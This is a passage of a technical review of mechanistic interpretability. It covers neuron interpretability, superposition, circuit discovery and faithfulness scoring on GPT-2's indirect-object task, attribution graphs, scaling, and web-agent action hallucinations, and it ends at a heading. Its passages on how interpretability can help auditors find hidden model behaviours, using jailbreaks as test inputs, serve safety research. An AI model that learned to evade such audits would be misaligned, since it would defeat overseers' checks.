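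Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the improved version. He concludes that the original's neurons were hard to interpret because design faults stopped the deep layers from learning properly, and that poor tools for viewing neurons made the problem look worse than it was.

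The retraining also let Cammarata compare the two explanations. Under superposition, a network packs unrelated features together when it runs out of neurons, so smaller versions should have more neurons that respond to arbitrary mixtures of features. He trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes and says that this didn't happen. In small networks one neuron responded to many kinds of car, and in larger ones separate neurons responded to particular cars. This is good evidence against superposition in InceptionV1, but it comes from a single vision architecture.

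Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity in language models to what he calls recursive generalization. One neuron began by detecting the letter pair "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these were unrelated functions, but its history shows how each led to the next. Knowing this history makes the neuron easier to explain afterwards but not much easier to predict, because someone who knew only about "iy" and "diy" couldn't be sure that it also detected the full phrase.

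Neurons in current models can have large negative activations as well as large positive ones, so Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately. In preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on what counts as a single job and on how weak an activation can be and still be included. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

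### Testing whether neurons are predictable

Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLP neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token. They tested three properties.

The first is sparsity. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' activations to zero at every step, the model's loss, a standard measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Bushnaq's warning about autoencoders also applies to the 2.9% rise, because a small percentage increase in a strong model's loss can represent a lot of lost training.

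The second is that neurons have few functions. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of the network drive a neuron and which later parts use its output, then used these connections to group its activations into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. This is a more demanding way to decide what a neuron does than reading the examples that activate it most, because it takes into account how the rest of the network uses the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, such as one that mostly concerns Colorado but also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

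To test the third property, predictability, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. A separate model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. The descriptions were also good enough to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting the simulated values for an ablated neuron's activations undid 73% of the repairable damage. The agents also used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

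A judge that is right 95% of the time can still be unreliable for finding the passages in which a neuron is active. Suppose it misjudges 5% of passages, whether or not the neuron is strongly active in them, and the neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 100. Among 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so about five out of six flagged passages would be mistakes. The simulation result is better evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses, because it measures an effect on the model's output.

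Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Earlier researchers had mostly asked what activates a neuron, while Shone and Dunlap asked what it then adds to the residual stream. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, so its effect can be much simpler than the range of inputs that activate it. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the text refers to the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it refers to the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if one considers only what activates it. An existing automated description of when it is active doesn't mention John.

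In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When neurons' outputs were moved to other layers, their meaning stayed roughly the same in most of those layers. Facts were more spread out. It usually took changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Under Shone and Dunlap's definition, the neuron for "John" counts as a success because its output has one meaning. But predicting when it will be active still requires knowing about both the Gospel and the password cracker, along with any other Johns in the training data. Knowing what a neuron's output means narrows down what the neuron can do on a new input, but isn't enough to predict whether it will do it.

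### Objections and a possible compromise

In *Media Monitor*'s summary of the MIT Technology Review article, Potts said that the October essay amounts to little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the essay interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought it gave the public an unrealistic idea of how much researchers understand. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

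Potts's first complaint is weaker now that Tigges and colleagues have published tests that others can repeat. One group has already repeated the sparsity test. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) used the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, had to keep for each token. In all four families of ordinary models (those that are not mixture-of-experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That number rose less in the other families, from 1.4-fold in Granite to about sixfold in Qwen3.

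These numbers support Potts's second complaint. Even if each of those 286,000 neurons had a clear one-line description, nobody could read them all to understand a single token. inneratom-ai also questions how far Goodfire's 7.8% applies beyond the experts it tested. The original test left untouched the model's one shared expert, which is always on. When that expert is included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, although ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

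Particular behaviours can need far fewer neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* describes a group of six neurons spread over six layers. Keeping these and four neurons that are always on, while removing the rest of the MLP computation in those layers, left the model's predictions on the relevant prompts largely unchanged. The same work found no such group for many other prompts, either because the computation is spread across many neurons or because the search missed the group.

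Neurons may be fairly clean while superposition is common elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the neurons of a well-trained model working near its full capacity, because the residual stream has much less room and so requires much more compression. Using overlapping directions everywhere would also create too much interference, and using neurons to correct the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Linsefors adds that one method of decomposing a model's parameters found fewer working parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. If this is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons while the three-feature example remains a fair picture of the residual stream.

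Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, hold the older view that superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but much of the difficulty they describe would remain under Linsefors's account. Two parts of a network can be strongly connected just because the directions they use in the residual stream happen to overlap. A person reading the parameters would mistake this connection for part of the mechanism. Turner and colleagues call such a connection an interference weight only if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

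### Which inputs the evidence covers

The same neuron can look simple or complicated depending on the prompts, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found with BERT. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises this point against both Goodfire publications. On this argument, a description that works on familiar text has passed only the easier test. A useful description should also tell a researcher more about what the model will do than they could learn by just reading the prompt. The post lists kinds of text that would make a harder test:

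- patterns invented for the occasion, which the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random words strung together
- odd tokens and phrases known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise late in training
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

The main results for neurons don't come from tests like these. The 2.9% rise in loss is an average, so errors could still be large on a few unusual prompts that depend on activations in the discarded 92.2%. The 95% accuracy is for telling passages that activate a neuron from random ones. Cammarata's 90% is a count of jobs and doesn't measure prediction, while Shone and Dunlap's 1% depends on which cases they sampled. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) did test neurons on practical tasks, including helping an auditor find hidden behaviours.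 Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Smith and colleagues' prompts remain the clearest test on shifted inputs, and on them the autoencoder features did worse than the raw activations.

Goodfire's synthesis test used new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in the corpus, which shows that a description can help someone find new inputs that activate a neuron. But the test can't reveal inputs that activate the neuron for a reason missing from the description, which are the ones a safety researcher would most want to find. If the agents' experiments on the Colorado neuron had never included a tornado, they could have written any amount of text about Denver and confirmed their description every time.

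In a harder version, researchers would fix the descriptions first and then choose text from the list above without looking at the neurons. They would predict each neuron's activation on every passage, including those where it should be inactive, and then run the model. They would also need passages that combine things that rarely occur together. Turner and colleagues report that many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku join features that were never active at the same time in millions of tokens. Such a connection has no effect on ordinary text, so experiments on that text would not reveal what it does, but a strange enough prompt could activate both features at once.

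## Finding and testing circuits

Researchers look for circuits to explain how a network gets from a prompt to an answer, which labels for single neurons or features don't do. The most studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues described it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022).

The task is to supply the next word of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and similar prompts. The answer should be "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by subtracting its logit for "John" from its logit for "Mary", where logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, which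 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The right name had the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts.

They also needed contrasting prompts to patch from. These used the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". The grammar is the same and a name should still come next, but no name appears twice, so the sentence doesn't determine which name is correct. Patching in activations from such a prompt therefore removes the information the task depends on and keeps most of the rest.

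### Tracing the answer backwards

Wang and colleagues first looked for the heads that directly affect the output. For each head, they ran the model on a normal prompt, but replaced what the head sent to the output with what it had sent on the matching three-name prompt. They kept the other heads' outputs unchanged, so any change came from that head's direct effect. Replacing the output of three heads in layers 9 and 10 caused a large drop in the logit difference. At the end of the prompt, these heads put most of their attention on "Mary", and further tests showed that they copy whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them name movers.

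They then looked for what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". They repeated the procedure with the name movers as the destination and found four heads that steer the name movers' attention away from "John". Going back one more step, they found the heads that detect the repeated name. In total, they found 26 heads of seven types.

| Type of head | Number | Role in the example |
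|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", find the first one and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | Record the same position, with the help of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | Carry this information to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
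| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy names to the output when the main name movers are ablated |

Together the heads roughly follow a three-step rule: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. The patching experiments also showed something the model's answers alone could not, which is that the early heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John" and little information about the name itself. When Wang and colleagues patched in a false position, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching in a different name at the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

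### Scoring a circuit

To check whether the 26 heads were enough, Wang and colleagues ablated all the others, replacing each one's output with its average over three-name prompts from the same template. The average contains no particular name, but it preserves what those prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next. With only the circuit's heads working normally, the logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. All the MLP blocks stayed on, and the model can't do the task without the MLP blocks after the first. The circuit therefore explains what the attention heads do, but not the rest of the computation.

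Researchers call this kind of score faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is an average score on the task, such as the logit difference. M is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every component is ablated. The empty circuit has to come into it because a model can lean towards one answer even with all its components ablated. Suppose the full model scores 3.5, the circuit 3.0 and the empty circuit 0.5. Then F is 2.5/3.0, or 0.83. A circuit that does no better than the empty one gets 0, and one that matches the full model's average gets 1.

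F can also be greater than 1, since a circuit that leaves out the negative name movers may favour "Mary" more strongly than the model does. Whether a score above 1 is good depends on the purpose, so Mueller and colleagues use two summary measures. To find components that help with the task, they use one that rewards high scores. To explain what the model does, they use one that penalises any distance from 1.

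Even a circuit that scores near 1 can be a poorer explanation than one that scores lower. Wang and colleagues tried a smaller circuit without the negative and backup name movers. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. Yet the smaller circuit left out two heads that have a large effect on the full model's output.

Finding the 26 heads took a lot of manual work, and later researchers automated the search. They usually work with connections between components, of which GPT-2 small has 32,491. The ACDC method removes connections one at a time and restores any whose removal changes the output too much. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) describes a faster approach, which estimates the effect of patching a connection instead of patching it. The estimate multiplies the change in the signal between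 the normal and contrasting prompts by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to that signal, so one set of runs can score every connection. It can be badly wrong if the output is insensitive to the signal at the normal prompt but sensitive to it at nearby values. The paper's version, EAP-IG, therefore averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. Hanna and colleagues keep the connections with the strongest estimated effects, and aim for a circuit with 1–2% of the total that recovers at least 85% of the model's performance.

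### The choice of ablation

The same circuit can pass or fail this 85% mark depending on what replaces the ablated activations. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues scored the 26-head circuit using three kinds of replacement. F was 0.956 with averages and 0.644 with activations from individual three-name prompts, a method called resampling. It was 0.906 with constants chosen to do the least harm, a method called optimal ablation that Li and Janson introduced in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024).

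Faithfulness scores also depend on other details of the procedure. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven published analyses and found that no two used the same procedure. They then varied the procedure for the 26-head circuit. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised its median score to well over 100% when they kept the token positions in Wang and colleagues' account. Ablating at every position lowered the scores. Averaging the percentages for individual prompts, instead of calculating one percentage from the averages, raised them substantially.

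Some of these choices change what the circuit has to explain. If the replacement is an average over three-name prompts, it already carries the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. If the replacement is zero, the circuit also has to include the components that make the model output a name. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program, so the correct circuit was known. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Resampling leaves them intact, so the connection looks unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys them, so it looks essential. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zero ablation and resampling gave opposite results for the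 same neurons.

Ablation also changes the inputs of the components that stay on. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this leads researchers to choose the wrong circuit. They took pairs of equally large circuits from the same search method and compared each circuit's faithfulness score with how often it gave the model's own answer on new prompts. Under resampling, the circuit with the higher score agreed with the model less often in 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. Choosing the higher-scoring circuit in those pairs lowered agreement by only one or two percentage points on average. Under zero ablation, the average loss stayed below 1.5 points for two of the four search methods but rose to about 4 and 12 points for the other two. Geng and colleagues also compared circuits they generated by randomly swapping connections in and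 out of a published circuit. On a task about years, zero ablation gave the worse circuit the higher score in 53.4% of these pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

Geng and colleagues then restored some of the normal signals in 100 of the wrongly ranked pairs, which corrected the ranking in 96. This is good evidence that the altered inputs partly caused the errors. But they measured agreement under resampling as well, so their standard for which circuit is better also depends on an ablation.

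### What a passing score establishes

A high score shows that, on the prompts tested and with the chosen replacements, the retained components can produce most of the model's average preference for the right answer. This is informative because randomly chosen circuits of similar size do far worse in Mueller and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues' circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names appeared twice, and the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without the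 circuit.

A high score doesn't show that the circuit is complete. If a model has two identical circuits, either of which can do the task alone, a researcher who finds only one will still get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model to see if the two still behaved alike. The two did when the heads were chosen at random or when a whole type was removed. But when the researchers searched for sets of heads that would make the two differ, they found some whose removal made them differ by as much as 87% of the original logit difference. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) proposes a simpler additional test, which is to ablate the circuit itself and measure how much the model's performance drops.

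The circuit may also not be the only one that would pass. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 small for circuits while penalising any overlap with those already found. They found two that chose the right name on every test prompt under zero ablation. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, had already found several circuits with zero error in much smaller networks.

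Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many mechanisms for the task. A more cautious explanation is that a search through 32,491 connections may find subsets that can solve the task on their own, whether or not the intact model relies on them. This seems to fit their most extreme example better. That circuit has just three connections, which run from the input through the first MLP block and a single attention head to the output, and it picks the right name 86.7% of the time. The head is number 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), which Wang and colleagues had classed as a negative name mover. In this circuit, the parts of the head that determine where it attends receive no input, so it presumably attends to all earlier tokens equally. It would then lower the score of "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. In the intact model, the same head attends mainly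 to "Mary" and works against the right answer. If the head does attend equally in the circuit, the three connections do the task by a method that the intact model doesn't use.

Another limitation is that faithfulness is an average. Miller and colleagues found large differences between individual prompts, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) also found that different templates activate different circuits, but they argue that such extreme scores are mostly harmless because they come from dividing by a small number. If the model prefers "Mary" by 0.01 and the circuit by 1, the score is 10,000%, although both give the same answer. But small divisors can't explain all of the extreme cases. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) compared the output probabilities of model and circuit directly,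 without this division, on a million pairs of prompts. The worst cases were still more than five standard deviations from the mean.

### The errors that circuits miss

An explanation of what a model does should also cover its mistakes, but researchers have often left these out. One half of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark discards every example that the model gets wrong. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested the mistakes separately. They gave GPT-2 small 100,000 prompts from the indirect object task and found 884 on which it preferred the wrong name. They then measured how often four circuits made the same choice as the model, first on prompts it got right and then on those it got wrong. These are the results with averages as the replacement:

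| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness F | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (average of three runs) | 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that doesn't repeat the model's mistake gives the right answer. The 26-head circuit was right on about 85% of the inputs the model got wrong. Even the EAP-IG circuit, which keeps a fifth of all the connections, was right on more than half of them.

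An overall average hides this because the errors are so rare. The 26-head circuit agreed with the model on about 98,620 of the 99,116 prompts that the model got right and on 134 of the 884 that it got wrong. Overall, it agreed on 98.8% of the 100,000 prompts. A simple program that always picks the name that appears once contains no information about how GPT-2 works and would reproduce none of its errors, but it would agree with the model on 99.1% of the prompts, slightly more than the circuit.

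The average logit difference is no more sensitive. Suppose that on each of its errors the model gives the wrong name a logit 0.5 higher than the right name, and that a circuit does the reverse on those prompts but matches the model on all others. The circuit's average would be less than 0.01 above the model's, at about 3.57 instead of 3.56, and F would hardly change.

The error rate depends on what counts as an error. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) scored GPT-2 small on its predicted next token and found it right only 79.7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues compared only the two names, so their results don't show how often the model ranks some other word above both.

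### How general the gap is

Three of the four circuits came from search methods that try to match the model's full output probabilities, including its mistakes, so the gap isn't simply due to the methods rewarding right answers. The rarity of wrong answers doesn't fully explain it either. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, Google's Gemma 2 2B gave wrong answers to 38.4% of the examples used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

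Results on a third task were more mixed. A small four-layer model had to predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation from 14 candidates, and got about 35% of the prompts wrong. With averages as replacements, a circuit that other researchers had found by hand reproduced 77.1% of the model's right answers and 35.8% of its errors. With resampling, the gap shrank to 8 points, mainly because agreement on right answers fell to 47.2%. An EAP-IG circuit of 500 connections reproduced 65.6% of the right answers and 69.4% of the errors. So a circuit can reproduce errors about as well as right answers, though this one missed about a third of each.

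Part of the gap may come from the model's uncertainty rather than from the errors themselves. A model is often unsure when it is wrong, and when two answers are nearly tied, a small inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse the choice. Zhang and colleagues checked this by pairing each error with a right answer on which the model's top two candidates were about as far apart as they were on the error. On ARC-Challenge with Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit with 2% of the connections agreed with 80.0% of all right answers but only 46.7% of the matched ones, which is lower than its 54.9% on errors. Uncertainty therefore explains the whole gap in that case. It explains much less on the indirect object task, where the 26-head circuit still agreed with 94.9% of the matched right answers but only 14.8% of the errors.

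### Adding the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues tried several ways to make a circuit reproduce the model's errors on the indirect object task. Giving errors half the total weight in an ACDC search raised the share of errors reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Adding heads to the 26-head circuit worked better. They searched for heads and token positions whose normal activity would restore the model's errors, and chose 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%.

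Random additions of the same kind reached at most 41.3%. Shifting the original circuit's output towards the repeated name, until it lost about as many right answers, reached only 20.4%. The chosen heads therefore help predict which prompts the model will get wrong, rather than just making the circuit less accurate. Overall agreement with the model rose by only 31 prompts in 26,000, because the larger circuit matched 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its right answers. The larger circuit is also harder to understand, because it has 89 heads at particular positions instead of 26.

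Some of the added heads affect the answer through heads that were already in the circuit. In one error, the model completed "Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney" instead of "Sara". Zhang and colleagues took the 137 newly reproduced errors and replaced the information that the added heads drew from the object, such as "bone", with what they would have drawn from "snack". This restored the right name in 107 cases. In 68 of those, the correction disappeared when they held the output of the S-inhibition heads fixed, so the object had been influencing how strongly the circuit steered away from the repeated name. The three-step rule leaves out the object, so someone relying on it would have had no reason to test different objects.

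## How much of a large model can be explained

Researchers needed 26 attention heads to explain how GPT-2 small picks one name over another, and dozens more to account for most of its mistakes. GPT-3, released in 2020, is about 1,400 times as large, and some models now have trillions of parameters. The table compares the two GPT models, counting connections as the circuit searches on GPT-2 small did.

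| | GPT-2 small | GPT-3 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 175 billion | 1,400-fold |
| Attention heads | 144 | 9,216 | 64-fold |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 | 4.7 million | 128-fold |
| Connections between components | 32,491 | 128 million | 3,900-fold |
| Pairs of heads | 10,296 | 42 million | 4,100-fold |

### What grows with size

The number of connections grows much faster than the number of heads because each head can receive input from every component in earlier layers. Patching the connections one at a time takes a separate run for each, and a run of GPT-3 takes about 1,400 times as much computation as a run of GPT-2 small. Searching all the connections in GPT-3 would therefore take more than five million times as much computation as in GPT-2 small. Gradient-based estimates avoid most of this computation. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability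 of Deep Neural Networks*, explain that these estimates need only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, however many components there are.

Groups of components are harder to assess, because these estimates treat each component separately and can miss attention heads that perform the same function. GPT-3 has 42 million pairs of heads and about 130 billion groups of three, so researchers need some idea of which groups to test. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes a related problem. Researchers can sometimes change a model's information about a concept by altering one part of the model, even when they have strong evidence that a different part stores that concept.

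Longer inputs also take more work to explain. At each position, an attention head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, which makes 210 weights for a 20-token prompt and about five billion for a 100,000-token prompt. The range of tasks grows too, and nobody has a list of everything a large model can do. The circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John" doesn't explain how the same model translates or adds.

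More computing power lets researchers do more runs and use longer prompts and larger replacement networks. But people still have to choose each task to study, find a contrasting prompt that isolates it, and decide how much detail the explanation needs. So far they have done this for very few tasks.

It's less clear whether individual neurons get harder to understand as models grow. Cirillo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw two pictures and had to say which one more strongly activated a given neuron in a vision network. People did better with neurons from the original network than with those from a scaled-up version. But Cammarata's larger vision networks had more specific neurons than his smaller ones.

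### Attribution graphs

The best-known attempt to trace mechanisms in a production model came from Anthropic in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another as the model processes a single prompt. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

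The researchers first train a kind of transcoder as a more readable replacement for the model's MLP blocks. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. A feature that would otherwise be repeated in successive layers can therefore appear just once. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

The replacement is only approximate. In an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the prompts. The researchers therefore correct it separately for each prompt they study. They run the original model, record its attention weights and rescaling factors, and hold these fixed. At every layer and position, they also add the difference between the original's MLP output and the replacement's. The corrected version matches the original's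 output exactly, but only because the researchers added back what the features failed to capture.

With the attention weights fixed, the influences on a feature simply add up. If feature s has activation aₛ and is connected to feature t with strength wₛₜ, its contribution is aₛwₛₜ, and the total input to t is

hₜ = bₜ + Σ aₛwₛₜ + eₜ

where bₜ is a constant and eₜ is the contribution of the added corrections. The sum also includes contributions from the tokens of the prompt. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a total input of 5, of which 2.5 comes from a feature for capitals, 1.5 from one for Texas and 1 from the corrections. The graph would then leave a fifth of that feature's input unexplained.

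A complete graph is far too large to read, so the researchers remove the parts that contribute least to the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about a fifth. They then group related features by hand, propose a mechanism, and test it by changing those features in the original model. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to get from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then to "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Testing the original model gives much better evidence than the graph alone, because the graph describes a replacement model that could have reached the right answer by a different route.

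Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the insight themselves, so the success rate on prompts from ordinary use could be quite different. Even in the successful cases, they said they had found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours each, 10,000 prompts would take one person about 15 working years.

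Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues extended the method in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, which breaks an attention score down into contributions from pairs of features. Building the graph from the model's own neurons would remove the need for a replacement model and its corrections. Arora and colleagues found in 2026 that neurons give descriptions as sparse as features do, which suggests that such graphs needn't be much larger.

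### How much AI agents can automate

Researchers had started using language models to label components well before this. In the OpenAI project that Cammarata started, GPT-4 described each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, using examples of text that activated them. The agents Goodfire used in 2026 could also run experiments on a neuron before describing it. Cammarata wants researchers to run such experiments "at agentic scale", and says he and his colleagues can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

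AI agents largely remove the shortage of labour for describing single neurons. A person who spent one minute on each of GPT-3's 4.7 million neurons would need about 39 working years, but thousands of agents can work at once. The task also grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Interactions between components remain difficult to explain because even agents can't test every group of components.

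When an automated check uses one model to write a description and another to make predictions from it, both models may overlook the same kind of text. Goodfire's simulation test partly avoids this problem, but someone still has to choose the text to run it on.

Adam Shai, drawing on his experience in neuroscience, doubts that more experiments will be enough. In an online comment, he wrote that many interpretability researchers seem to assume neuroscience would be solved if scientists could easily record and alter any neural activity and run many more experiments. He thinks basically the same problems hold back interpretability and the part of neuroscience most like it. If he's right, agents will produce many more correct local results without necessarily helping researchers explain the whole model.

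### Explaining why an agent fails

Most of the methods so far were developed on short prompts with one correct next word. An agent instead chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on one common mistake, in which a web agent tries to use a button or search box that the page doesn't have.

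Researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on live websites. At each step they gave it a list of the available actions and counted any action not on the list as hallucinated. The model hallucinated 32.6% of its 2,071 actions. For example, when it had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's website, it tried to type in a search box that didn't exist, although it could have clicked "Shop".

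Aghzal and colleagues first looked for the components responsible for hallucinated actions. Starting from steps with valid actions, they amplified the output of one MLP block at a time and, separately, added noise to one attention head at a time. Some of these changes produced invalid actions, but these actions did not resemble the model's own mistakes, which were well formed and plausible, such as "Search make, model, or keyword". One change instead produced a string beginning "VA R-1000000000". Changing components together helped only a little. The best of many combinations corrected 8.9% of hallucinations and spoiled 2.4% of valid actions, or about 29 corrected and 16 spoiled in every 1,000 actions.

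They had similar trouble finding the part of the input responsible. Patching showed that the list of actions mattered far more than the task description. But these lists are long and differ from page to page, so this finding is much less useful than knowing that the answer depends on the word "Colosseum". In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same item, so it could recover the item from the record of its past actions even when the researchers corrupted the list.

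Patching also needs two runs that differ in one controlled way, and an agent's runs rarely do. The researchers tried to create matched pairs by removing from the list the valid action the model had chosen, but the model then hallucinated in only 38% of cases. Once it took a different action, it saw a different page, so the two runs were no longer comparable after one step.

Probes worked much better. One that read the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, had an AUC of 0.80, which means it would score a random hallucinated action higher than a random valid one 80% of the time. The researchers then steered the model by changing its activations, as it began to name the page element, along a direction found by a later probe. This corrected up to 85% of hallucinations and turned 7% of valid actions into hallucinations. At those rates, hallucinations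 per 1,000 actions would fall from 326 to about 96. An action counts as corrected if it is on the list, so it may still not help with the task.

It isn't clear what the steering direction represents. When Aghzal and colleagues changed the list from JSON, a format for structured data, to a numbered list, the probes became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. At the point where the model starts to name the element, a probe also did well on the first layer, before the model had done much computation. It may have relied partly on surface clues, such as the kind of action the model had just written. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't clarify what the direction represents, because the features that differed most between hallucinated and valid actions mostly promoted unrelated tokens.

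The study covers one model and one type of failure, and such decisions might be easier to locate in a larger agent. Comparable runs would still be hard to find, because that difficulty comes from how agents work rather than the model's size.

### Full or partial understanding

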